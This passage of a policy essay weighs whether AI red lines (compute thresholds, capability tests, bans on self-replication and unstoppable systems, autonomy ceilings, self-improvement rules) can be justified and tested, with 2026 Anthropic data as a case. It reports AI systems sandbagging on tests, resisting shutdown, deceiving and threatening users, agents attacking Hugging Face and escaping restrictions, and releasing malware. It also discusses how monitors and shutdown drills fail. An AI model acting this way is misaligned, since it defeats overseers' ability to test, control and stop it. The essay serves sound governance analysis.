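Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in one helpful respect, because few companies build it. Otherwise it has most of the features the article associates with badly managed risks: unfamiliar causes of harm, effects that depend on how people respond, and broad, loosely defined abilities. Setting limits late also works only if the damage builds slowly. The article counts the record on pollution as a success only if nature doesn't suddenly collapse or change irreversibly, and premise 2 is a prediction of irreversible harm.

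Collingridge himself advised societies to keep their options open by preferring technologies whose mistakes they could correct and by not relying on any single one. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought many small units leave more room to change course than a few very large ones with specialised, expensive infrastructure. By that standard, mistakes will be hard to correct in an economy that depends on a few huge AI models, even if AGI never arrives.

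The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI can improve so quickly that governments have to decide with little evidence. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. This dilemma is harsher than Collingridge's, because he expected late control to be expensive but still possible.

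### Precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before science has proved it. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Strong forms put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Bengio comes close to a strong form when he writes that, with perfect coordination, people could simply apply the principle by avoiding any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing uncontrolled AGI.

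The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side. A regulator who delays a new drug protects some patients from its side effects but lets others die without it, so the principle counts against both approval and delay. Sunstein thought people miss this because they notice vivid dangers and neglect the rest. By the same reasoning, if a ban on superintelligence would delay cures, as Zuckerberg believes, the strong principle also counts against the ban.

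Sunstein made an exception for cases where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. He thought governments could then justify special measures to prevent it, as long as they considered the cost and any new dangers the measures might create. AGI seems to fit, because the outcome people fear most is extinction and they disagree about whether anyone can estimate its probability. But the exception doesn't determine which limit to choose. Opponents of a worldwide ban can point to a different catastrophe, such as a lasting tyranny built on the power to enforce the ban, and Sunstein's conditions would require governments to weigh that as well.

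### What irreversibility adds

Economists have a narrower argument for caution that does not rely on worst cases. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much preserving it will be worth. Suppose developing a valley is worth 60, while preserving it will turn out to be worth either 100 or 10, with equal probability. Preservation is worth 55 on average, so a planner who must decide once and for all should develop.

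But a planner who can wait for the answer without losing anything will preserve the valley if it proves to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise. This yields either 100 or 60, for an average of 80. The extra 20 is the valley's quasi-option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. It arises because the planner can develop the valley later but can't restore it once it's developed, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

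This irreversibility effect favours early limits on AGI if governments can lift the limits later but nobody can undo the harm, and waiting if the limits are harder to undo than the harm they prevent. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a treaty that takes years to amend than for ordinary laws, which Colorado's quick replacement of its AI Act suggests are easier to change.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how fast a society should adopt a technology that might do irreversible damage. Daron Acemoglu is the economist who signed the *Global Call*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If so, it damages every sector that uses it, in proportion to how powerful it has become, and some sectors can't switch back.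 Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society gradually becomes more confident. A sector should switch once

output gained now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × long-run loss from being stuck

Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and usually speed up later. In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance would still be about 8 per cent. Under the best path, adoption reaches every sector in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and in almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

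When a technology's potential damage exceeds its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology. In one example, a sector whose damage would be three times its output stands to lose the equivalent of about 190 years of its present output if it gets stuck with the slower-growing technology, and about 1,050 years with the faster one. A short delay would sacrifice little output by comparison. When the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

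In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve matters by taxing its use, or by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They warn that the conclusions depend on their assumptions. The 60-year figure is especially sensitive to them, because it comes from a growth rate just below the 4 per cent rate at which they discount the future. The model is also about adoption, so it supports limits on uses more directly than limits on development. But harm can come before adoption, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any sector had adopted them.

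Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful and doing damage of 4 in each. Adopting it everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4), but reveals whether it is harmful. If society can then abandon a harmful technology, it has a 70 per cent chance of gaining another 1 in the second period, so it gains 0.5 on average over the two periods. If it can't, it loses another 0.2 on average, for a total loss of 0.4.

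Fast adoption can be the careful choice when people learn by using a technology and can stop using it. Those conditions reasonably describe AI in many offices, but they are a poor description of loss of control, which people could not reverse by choosing to stop. Much of the evidence about that danger also comes from laboratories, as it did in July, so governments can collect it without spreading the technology through the economy.

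### Acting now or waiting

A simple model makes the choice more precise. Let *p* be the chance that AGI would be catastrophic without limits, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of limits. Early limits remove a share *e* of the risk. If governments wait for evidence, there is a chance *q* that it arrives too late for them to act on. The expected costs are

acting now: *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

waiting: *qpL* + (1 − *q*)*pc*

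In the model, a government that acts now bears the burden of the limits whether or not AGI turns out to be dangerous, and it still faces any risk the limits don't remove. A government that waits bears no burden if AGI turns out to be safe. If AGI is dangerous, the government either acts too late and suffers the full loss, or imposes limits in time and bears only their burden. One assumption is that these late limits work perfectly.

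This example uses *p* = 0.05, the median in the survey that Bengio cites, and illustrative values of *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 20. If early limits remove half the risk, acting now costs 20 + 25 = 45. Waiting costs 1 + 49*q*, so acting now is better only if *q* is above about 0.90. If early limits remove 90 per cent of the risk, acting now costs 25 and is better if *q* is above about 0.49. The table shows how this break-even value of *q* changes with each of the other numbers.

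| Assumption | Break-even *q* if limits remove 50% of the risk | Break-even *q* if limits remove 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe 2%, not 5% | Acting now never wins | Acting now never wins |
| Chance of catastrophe 10% | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Limits cost 5, not 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Loss of 10,000, not 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Two people who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree about whether to act now. One may think that early limits would work well and later ones would come too late, while the other thinks that early limits would work poorly and later ones would come in time. With the starting values, early limits that remove less than 40 per cent of the risk are not worth setting, even if later ones would certainly come too late.

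The value of *q* is higher for a slow treaty than for a quick state law, and higher for anyone who expects AGI soon. So the same person could consistently want treaty talks to begin at once and be willing to wait before supporting a domestic ban.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats an early limit as permanent, but governments can revise limits. Suppose that lifting them when AGI proves safe recovers half their cost, and that tightening them in time removes the rest of the risk. The break-even value of *q* then falls from 0.90 to about 0.40 if the limits initially remove half the risk, and from 0.49 to about 0.22 if they initially remove 90 per cent. This is the irreversibility effect again, and it gives supporters of early limits a strong reason to make them easy to change. The advantage disappears if a government would never lift a limit, or if companies could stop it from tightening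 one.

A badly placed limit could increase the risk, for example by pushing research into secrecy or into countries with less careful developers. In that case *e* would be negative, and acting now would be worse than doing nothing, however large the danger. This possibility counts most against limits on development, whose effects are hard to foresee.

The model also assumes that the evidence arrives on its own. But some facts about AI emerge only when people build it, which is why Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. A limit that stops the building could therefore delay the evidence that would show whether the limit is necessary. But building a more capable system to study it could cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

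The chance of catastrophe and the size of the loss are the least reliable numbers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to estimate the risks of advanced AI. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and giving each a probability. To do this they must know in advance how the system can fail, but general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. The 5 per cent figure is therefore an opinion, and in the table, lowering it to 2 per cent reverses the decision.

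Some people regard extinction as an unlimited loss. In this model, as *L* grows, the cost of limits and the chance of catastrophe stop affecting the choice, and acting now is better only if *e* is greater than 1 − *q*, meaning that early limits are more likely than waiting to prevent the catastrophe. So an infinite *L* does not by itself justify early limits, although the reasoning of Pascal's wager suggests that any probability above zero would justify any cost. Bengio thinks the possible losses are finite but unacceptable, which makes AI an ordinary problem for decision theory.

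### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Many people who want governments to wait ask for "evidence-based" AI policy. When Newsom vetoed California's stricter AI bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published the same year by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argued that before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should "meet a high evidentiary standard". It called for researchers to classify the risks, measure how much AI adds to each, classify the possible policies, and draw up a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

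Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring evidence of harm before regulating AI can prevent governments from obtaining that evidence. Companies hold much of the information and choose what to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes deceived and threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but they have more difficulty detecting its subtler associations.

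Evidence is weakest for harms that haven't happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record. The example is a reason for caution about Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which every year without harm is reassuring. Such a year is less reassuring for AI than for a technology that stays much the same, because next year's AI model may have abilities that this year's lacks.

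Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which promoted doubt to delay regulation. They point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose company ties held by five of its 17 authors, one of whom was Meta's vice-president of AI research. A note later added to the article says that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The article should have disclosed these interests, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

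Casper and colleagues are most useful where they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation restricts what developers may do with AI, while process regulation restricts how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, and requiring nutrition labels is process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce knowledge and usually cost much less.

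Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for governments, including registers of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Companies would also have to document their shutdown procedures, and courts could compare one company's safety records with another's. Without such duties, companies have a reason not to record dangers, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's worried email may later be used against them in court. Of the seven jurisdictions the paper compared in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents, though California has since added one.

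The events of 2026 support their case. Anthropic discovered its three breaches in a voluntary review, so a government that waited for evidence without requiring anyone to collect it might never have heard of them.

The two sides disagree less than their dispute suggests. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that Bommasani and his co-authors also favour a registry, testing and incident reports, but object that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in providing them. Neither article argues for an immediate ban on superintelligence. Most of the red lines in the *Global Call* are substantive rules, so their supporters must also argue that the harm is irreversible and that later rules would probably come too late. That argument is much stronger for self-replicating AI than for social scoring, which a government can abolish after it has begun.

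### Limits that wait for a trigger

A conditional limit is a rule that lawmakers write now but that applies only after a specified event, such as a model passing a test of its ability to copy itself. The International AI Safety Report describes this as one way to ease the evidence dilemma. OpenAI's promise to halt development at a critical level of cyberattack skill is a voluntary example. Another way to ease the dilemma is to apply the limit from the start and lift it for developers who provide evidence of safety. The Beijing scientists' demand for proof is an example of this approach.

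A conditional limit needs both a trigger and a consequence. In June 2026 the American government had a trigger in Trump's order but no consequence attached to it, and then restricted Anthropic's models without a published trigger.

Writing the law in advance reduces the chance of being too late, and most of the burden arises only if the danger appears. Suppose the chance of being too late is 0.6 in the worked model. Waiting then leads to a loss of about 30, and acting now leads to a loss of 45 or 25, depending on how well early limits work. If preparing a conditional limit adds a loss of 1 and lowers the chance of being too late to 0.2, the total loss is about 12.

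An unreliable trigger can cancel this advantage. If it misses a quarter of the dangerous systems it could have caught in time, and 30 per cent of safe systems set it off, the total rises to about 27, slightly worse than acting now with limits that remove 90 per cent of the risk. The case for conditional limits therefore depends on whether anyone can write a reliable trigger, which is partly a technical matter.

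Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar policy by a different argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the public about the harm their products may do, and that regulators can't observe what developers believe. Under these assumptions, a tax meant to make developers account for the harm will fail, because its effect depends on those beliefs. The best policy is instead to have a regulator either permit a release or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the product. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Anthropic did something like this voluntarily in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos.

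Trials of this kind work best when people can withdraw the product afterwards, as when a hospital stops using a new AI medical assistant. They would not be enough for a system that could cause irreversible harm during the trial or while still in training. For such a system, the trigger for limits has to be an earlier warning sign, and it has to apply inside the company developing the system.

Lawmakers must also decide whether a limit applies when evidence is missing, for example because a company refuses to run a test or the testers disagree about the result. Applying the limit by default puts the burden of the uncertainty on developers and gives them a reason to help resolve it. Otherwise the public bears the risk, and a developer may gain by leaving the test undone. For reversible harm, a government could reasonably let the developer continue while the testers settle their disagreement.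 For irreversible harm, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours applying the limit first, provided the government can lift it quickly once the evidence arrives.

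## Whether limits can be written precisely enough to test

A trigger, like any other limit, is useful only if different inspectors would apply it the same way. A company can't comply with a rule, and a court can't enforce it, if nobody can tell whether someone has broken it. Premise 4 also requires the rule to address the danger people fear and to apply to systems that don't exist yet. AI researchers disagree about whether one rule can meet all these requirements.

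### What AI researchers think of red lines

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research and discussed red lines with them. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The interviewers found 15 through published papers and conference workshops, and the other ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

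Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over whether red lines were a good way to deal with it, and the supporters also expected practical problems. The interviewers had defined a red line as a limit whose crossing should set off "a big response" from developers or governments. That is closer to a threshold than to an absolute ban, so the doubts were not only about outright bans.

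The interviewees named three obstacles, and the most basic was specifying the limit. A forecaster at a non-profit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The phrase "autonomous self-improvement" describes what people fear but gives an inspector nothing to measure. A score on a named test is easy to measure, but a safe model can reach it and a dangerous one can fall short.

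Verification was another obstacle. A scientist at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were keeping the rules, and some interviewees thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The remaining obstacle was setting a line early enough to have an effect but not so early that it could block useful work. One company researcher expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. A former company researcher was more favorable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

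Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often saying so without being asked. The most common suggestions were that companies report how far they have automated their research and reveal more about the models they use internally. Transparency avoids the need to choose a threshold, but companies still need a definition of automation before they can report it.

The balance of opinion among the interviewees is weak evidence because the interviewers used Claude to sort the transcripts by position, only one author identified the themes, and the interviews took place before the incidents of 2026. But the difficulty of writing limits precisely enough to test doesn't depend on how many people raised it, and it affects limits on computing power, abilities, behaviour and autonomy in different ways.

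### Computing power

The EU and California both set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" by default once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold ten times as high, at 10^26, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Companies may cross either threshold if they carry out the duties it triggers.

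A developer can estimate in advance how many operations it will take to train a model. A common formula multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

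Computing power is attractive as a measure mainly because a limit on it can be precise and testable. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a company knows how large its run will be before it has a model to test. Chips and electricity use leave records that an auditor can check. Large runs are too expensive for small developers, so the limit would not apply to them.

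But the link between computation and ability is loose. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks, such as coding and search. Until then, OpenAI had used about 100 times as much computation for each numbered generation as for the one before.

Pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, used to take about 100 times as much computation as post-training, in which developers refine the model. Around September 2024, researchers made post-training so much more productive that they could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train would now cost $20 million and $2 million. The computation counted under a law would therefore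 fall by about nine tenths, with no loss of ability.

A threshold can therefore cover the wrong models. Epoch AI noted that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a common outside estimate, most of those models used less than 6 × 10^25 and would have fallen below California's threshold. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more computation than they did but did not clearly outperform the best of them. This mismatch affected a whole generation of models, but it may be temporary, since Epoch AI expected the older pattern to return with GPT-6.

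Lawmakers also have to decide which computation to count. GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 if the experiments leading up to it are included. A large model can write training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's own training should count toward the small one's total. The preamble to the EU's Act counts generating such data but doesn't mention training the model that generates it. A count of training computation also misses improvements made after training. Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with different software around the same model, and neither threshold would have reflected the improvement.

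These faults matter less if regulators use computing power only to choose which models need closer attention. The EU uses it roughly this way, since a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The faults are more serious for Aguirre's caps, which limit computation itself.

### Tested abilities

A threshold based on a model's abilities is a more direct measure of danger, and it applies regardless of how efficient the model is. Testers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and a duty applies if the model completes enough of them.

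The problem is that tests quickly become too easy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models master within months tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

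A test that every new model passes can no longer show that a model is safely below a limit. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The employees may well have been right, but a regulator could hardly let a company's legal duties depend on a survey of its own staff.

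Models can also recognise that they are being tested. They might then behave better than they would in ordinary use, or they might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites experiments in which models have sandbagged. It can also be dangerous for a model to believe wrongly that it is in a test, as when Mythos 5 released malicious software on the real internet.

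Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into the practice network, it has the ability, whatever it believed at the time. If it doesn't, it may lack the ability, but it may also not have tried, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Testers can reduce this doubt, but cannot eliminate it, by training the model to do its best on the task, looking inside it for signs that it recognises a test, and comparing the results with records of real use.

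Someone also has to decide what score is too high. Ideally, a regulator would start with the greatest risk society is willing to accept and work back to the level of ability that creates it. Jackson and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act, California's law and the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul call on developers to assess large-scale risks but largely leave the methods undefined. Most research on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without giving their probabilities, so a regulator can't easily derive a threshold from it.

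### Forbidden behaviour

A limit on behaviour needs no passing score, because a single act is a breach. According to the World Economic Forum article, a good red line is clear enough to measure, forbids something obviously and severely harmful, and applies the same way everywhere. Several familiar red lines do not meet these criteria. Whether an answer helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction depends on what that person already knows and intends. Countries also differ in their defamation law and in which groups their discrimination law protects.

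A ban on self-replication is easier to test, but only if it is drafted carefully, because copying is routine in computing. A cloud service starts extra copies of a model when demand rises, and an agent may launch other agents to share its work. A workable ban would apply to a system that moves its own parameters to a computer its developer doesn't control and starts running there without a named person's approval. Investigators could look for breaches in network records. OpenAI's account of what its agents took in July, for example, included no copy of a model.

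Such records show a breach only after it has happened. Enforcing the wider limit in the *Global Call*, which covers systems *capable* of replicating themselves, would require testing systems before they do so. Testers could put a system in a sealed environment with a stand-in for its own parameters, some money and access to rented computers, and see how many of the steps needed for replication it completes. Because this tests ability, a failure would again not prove that the system is incapable.

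A ban on systems that people can't shut down is harder to specify, because shutting down a system depends on the organisation as well as the machine. An inspector could order a drill and time how long a company takes to stop every copy of a model and cancel its passwords. OpenAI might have failed such a drill in July, when it overlooked a version of the research models it had reported shutting down.

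But a drill shows only that people can stop a system that isn't resisting. Boddy and Joseph cite tests in which models took extreme measures to avoid shutdown, and a more capable system might resist only when it expected to succeed. Applied literally, the ban would also prohibit publishing any model's parameters, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

Some researchers would rather measure the dispositions behind behaviour. Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, had seven models make about 397,000 choices between pairs of values, kinds of evidence and sources of information. One proposed red line is that a model must not choose security over competing values in 95 per cent or more of cases, and GPT-5 nano crossed it at 96.6 per cent. The measurement is precise and anyone can repeat it, but nobody knows how well it indicates danger. Lee set the thresholds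 by what was unusual among those seven models, and acknowledges that the link between a model's rankings and its actual behaviour still needs validation.

### Ceilings on autonomy

Boddy and Joseph want regulators to limit a system's agency separately from its intelligence, and they divide agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how firmly a system keeps to its own preferences from one task to the next. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking anyone. Goal persistence is its continued pursuit of a goal after its first attempts fail.

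Boddy and Joseph propose measuring traits such as persistence from a model's internal activity. Researchers would record that activity in scenarios that call for more or less persistence, then train a simple statistical tool, called a linear probe, to read the level from it. A related tool would change the activity to raise or lower persistence, which an operator could adjust with a slider running from −1 to 1. Regulators could then set an absolute ceiling for all agents and lower ceilings for those in sensitive settings. Boddy and Joseph argue that it would be harder for a deceptive model to fool a probe than a test of its answers.

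Boddy and Joseph report no experiments with the sliders and say the approach still needs validation across different fields and kinds of agent. An operator could also turn a slider back up after an inspection. Choosing the right setting may be difficult. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have little independence but high persistence, to make them reliable. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt this advice, since OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent.

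Regulators can limit independence more simply by restricting what people may allow an agent to do. They could specify how long it may run before a person reviews its work, how much money it may spend and which computers it may reach. An inspector can check these restrictions in the agent's settings and logs. The rules would apply to every business that runs agents, so they would need to be cheap to follow. They would fail if an agent got around its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did.

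### A rule against self-improvement

Lists of red lines often include some version of the rule "no AI may significantly improve itself without authorisation". Its key terms are too imprecise for a law. "Itself" suggests a system that rewrites its own code, whereas in practice a company uses one model to help build the next. "Significantly" sets no numerical threshold, and one of Field and colleagues' interviewees thought the idea of self-improvement was loose enough to include compilers, the ordinary programs that translate and optimise code. If "authorisation" means any human approval, a company can comply by having a manager sign off each training run, without changing how it develops AI.

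A usable rule has to specify whom it binds, what they measure, what counts as evidence and what happens when they exceed the limit. The table gives two versions that bind the same companies and have the same consequence, but in one the companies measure who does the research and in the other they measure how fast AI advances.

| Part of the rule | Share of research | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
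| Subject | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including models it uses only in-house | The same |
| Measure | AI leads more than 25 per cent of the company's AI research | The company's models have improved at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much, for six months, and AI is the main cause |
| Evidence | A monthly random sample of work records, which outside auditors rate | Scores for released and unreleased models on a fixed set of tests, with an auditor's analysis of the causes |
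| Consequence | The company tells the regulator within a week and may not use new models for AI research until the regulator authorises it | The same |

The 25 per cent figure is arbitrary. The doubling comes from Anthropic's safety policy. OpenAI's framework has a similar threshold, which is reached when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. The two companies therefore disagree considerably about what rate of progress is too fast.

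### Applying the rule to Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

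According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by sorting about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then studied how each kind of task was being done, and separate Claude models assigned the levels.

On this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, which put Anthropic just over the 25 per cent line. If each of the 378 most detailed categories counted equally, one percentage point would be about four categories, so rating a few of them differently could put the company back under the line. The raters were also versions of Claude, so they were rating their own system's work.

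The choice of level matters even more than the choice of percentage. More than 90 per cent of the research was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic would therefore be far over a 25 per cent limit set at level 3, just over one set at level 4 and far below one set at level 5. A company could also lower its figure without slowing down by having staff direct more of the intermediate steps, which would move work from level 4 to level 3. A rule based on code would have taken effect sooner, since by June Claude was already writing most of the code Anthropic merged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*.

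In an August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic would therefore have needed permission to use new models for AI research under the rule about the share of research, but could have kept using them without permission under the rule that sets the limit at a doubling of speed.

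By November the second answer was in dispute. Anthropic had let METR review internal data and interview staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment's main estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

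Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from this that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In its stock market filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised a report on where the company stood.

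Part of the difficulty is deciding what AI caused. As Cotra summarises Anthropic's policy, the company crosses its line when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and this is "plausibly attributable" to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60 per cent of the extra speed. AI has raised the pace from 1 to 1.6, and other causes have supplied the rest. Whether Anthropic has crossed its line depends on whether AI must explain all of the doubling or only most of it. The rule in the table avoids this ambiguity by requiring only that AI be the main cause.

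The measured rate of progress depends on choices that a law would have to settle. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic fitted trend lines to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, letting the line bend at the release of a chosen model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that progress appeared to speed up by a factor of 1.86 if the bend came at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it came at the later Opus 4.6. So few models follow a late bend that one strong release, here Mythos Preview, can determine the slope. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, while including recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9.

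The doubling rule more directly measures the danger people fear, which is progress too fast to supervise. But by the time the regulator can act, six months at double speed have already produced a year of progress at the old pace. The rule about the share of research gives an earlier warning, but companies can manipulate it more easily. A legislature could use both, so that a rising share of AI-led work triggers an inspection, and the restriction on new models follows only if inspectors find that progress has sped up.

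Neither version measures whether people are still in control. Anthropic has also published some evidence on that. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passed about 50 to people. A law could require monitoring of every action, and auditors could confirm from the logs that it took place, but the logs would not show how many dangerous actions the monitor had missed.

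### What is testable today, and who should prove it

Premise 4 is true of some limits but not of others. Auditors can already check how much computation went into a training run, what an agent has permission to do, and whether a company can stop its own systems in a drill. Investigators can establish whether someone used AI for a forbidden purpose. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but nobody can reliably show that a model lacks one, or that it would never copy itself or resist shutdown in an untested situation. There is also no validated way to measure a system's agency. Limits on self-improvement are partly testable, because auditors can see how much research AI does but can only roughly estimate its effect on progress.

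When the evidence is this rough, whether a restriction applies depends on who has the burden of proof. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values both below and above 2, so neither a regulator nor a company could use it to prove whether progress has doubled. A restriction triggered by doubling would therefore apply if the company had to prove that progress had not doubled, but not if the regulator had to prove that it had.

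When harm could be irreversible, the company should bear the burden of proof, because it holds most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it might help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to keep it from competitors, though McCandlish accepts that it makes METR's work harder to check. If the regulator had the burden of proof, each redaction would also make the rule harder to enforce. A law could let officials read the full evidence in confidence, but they might still be unsure what it meant, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

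The company also needs a standard of proof that it can meet. The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the gold standard for software, but developers of today's large models probably couldn't supply it. A more realistic standard is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. A developer would explain which dangerous abilities it had tested for, how hard the testers had tried to bring them out, and which safeguards would work if the tests were wrong. Where tests can't rule out an ability, the case would have to rest on containment and monitoring, which inspectors can examine directly.

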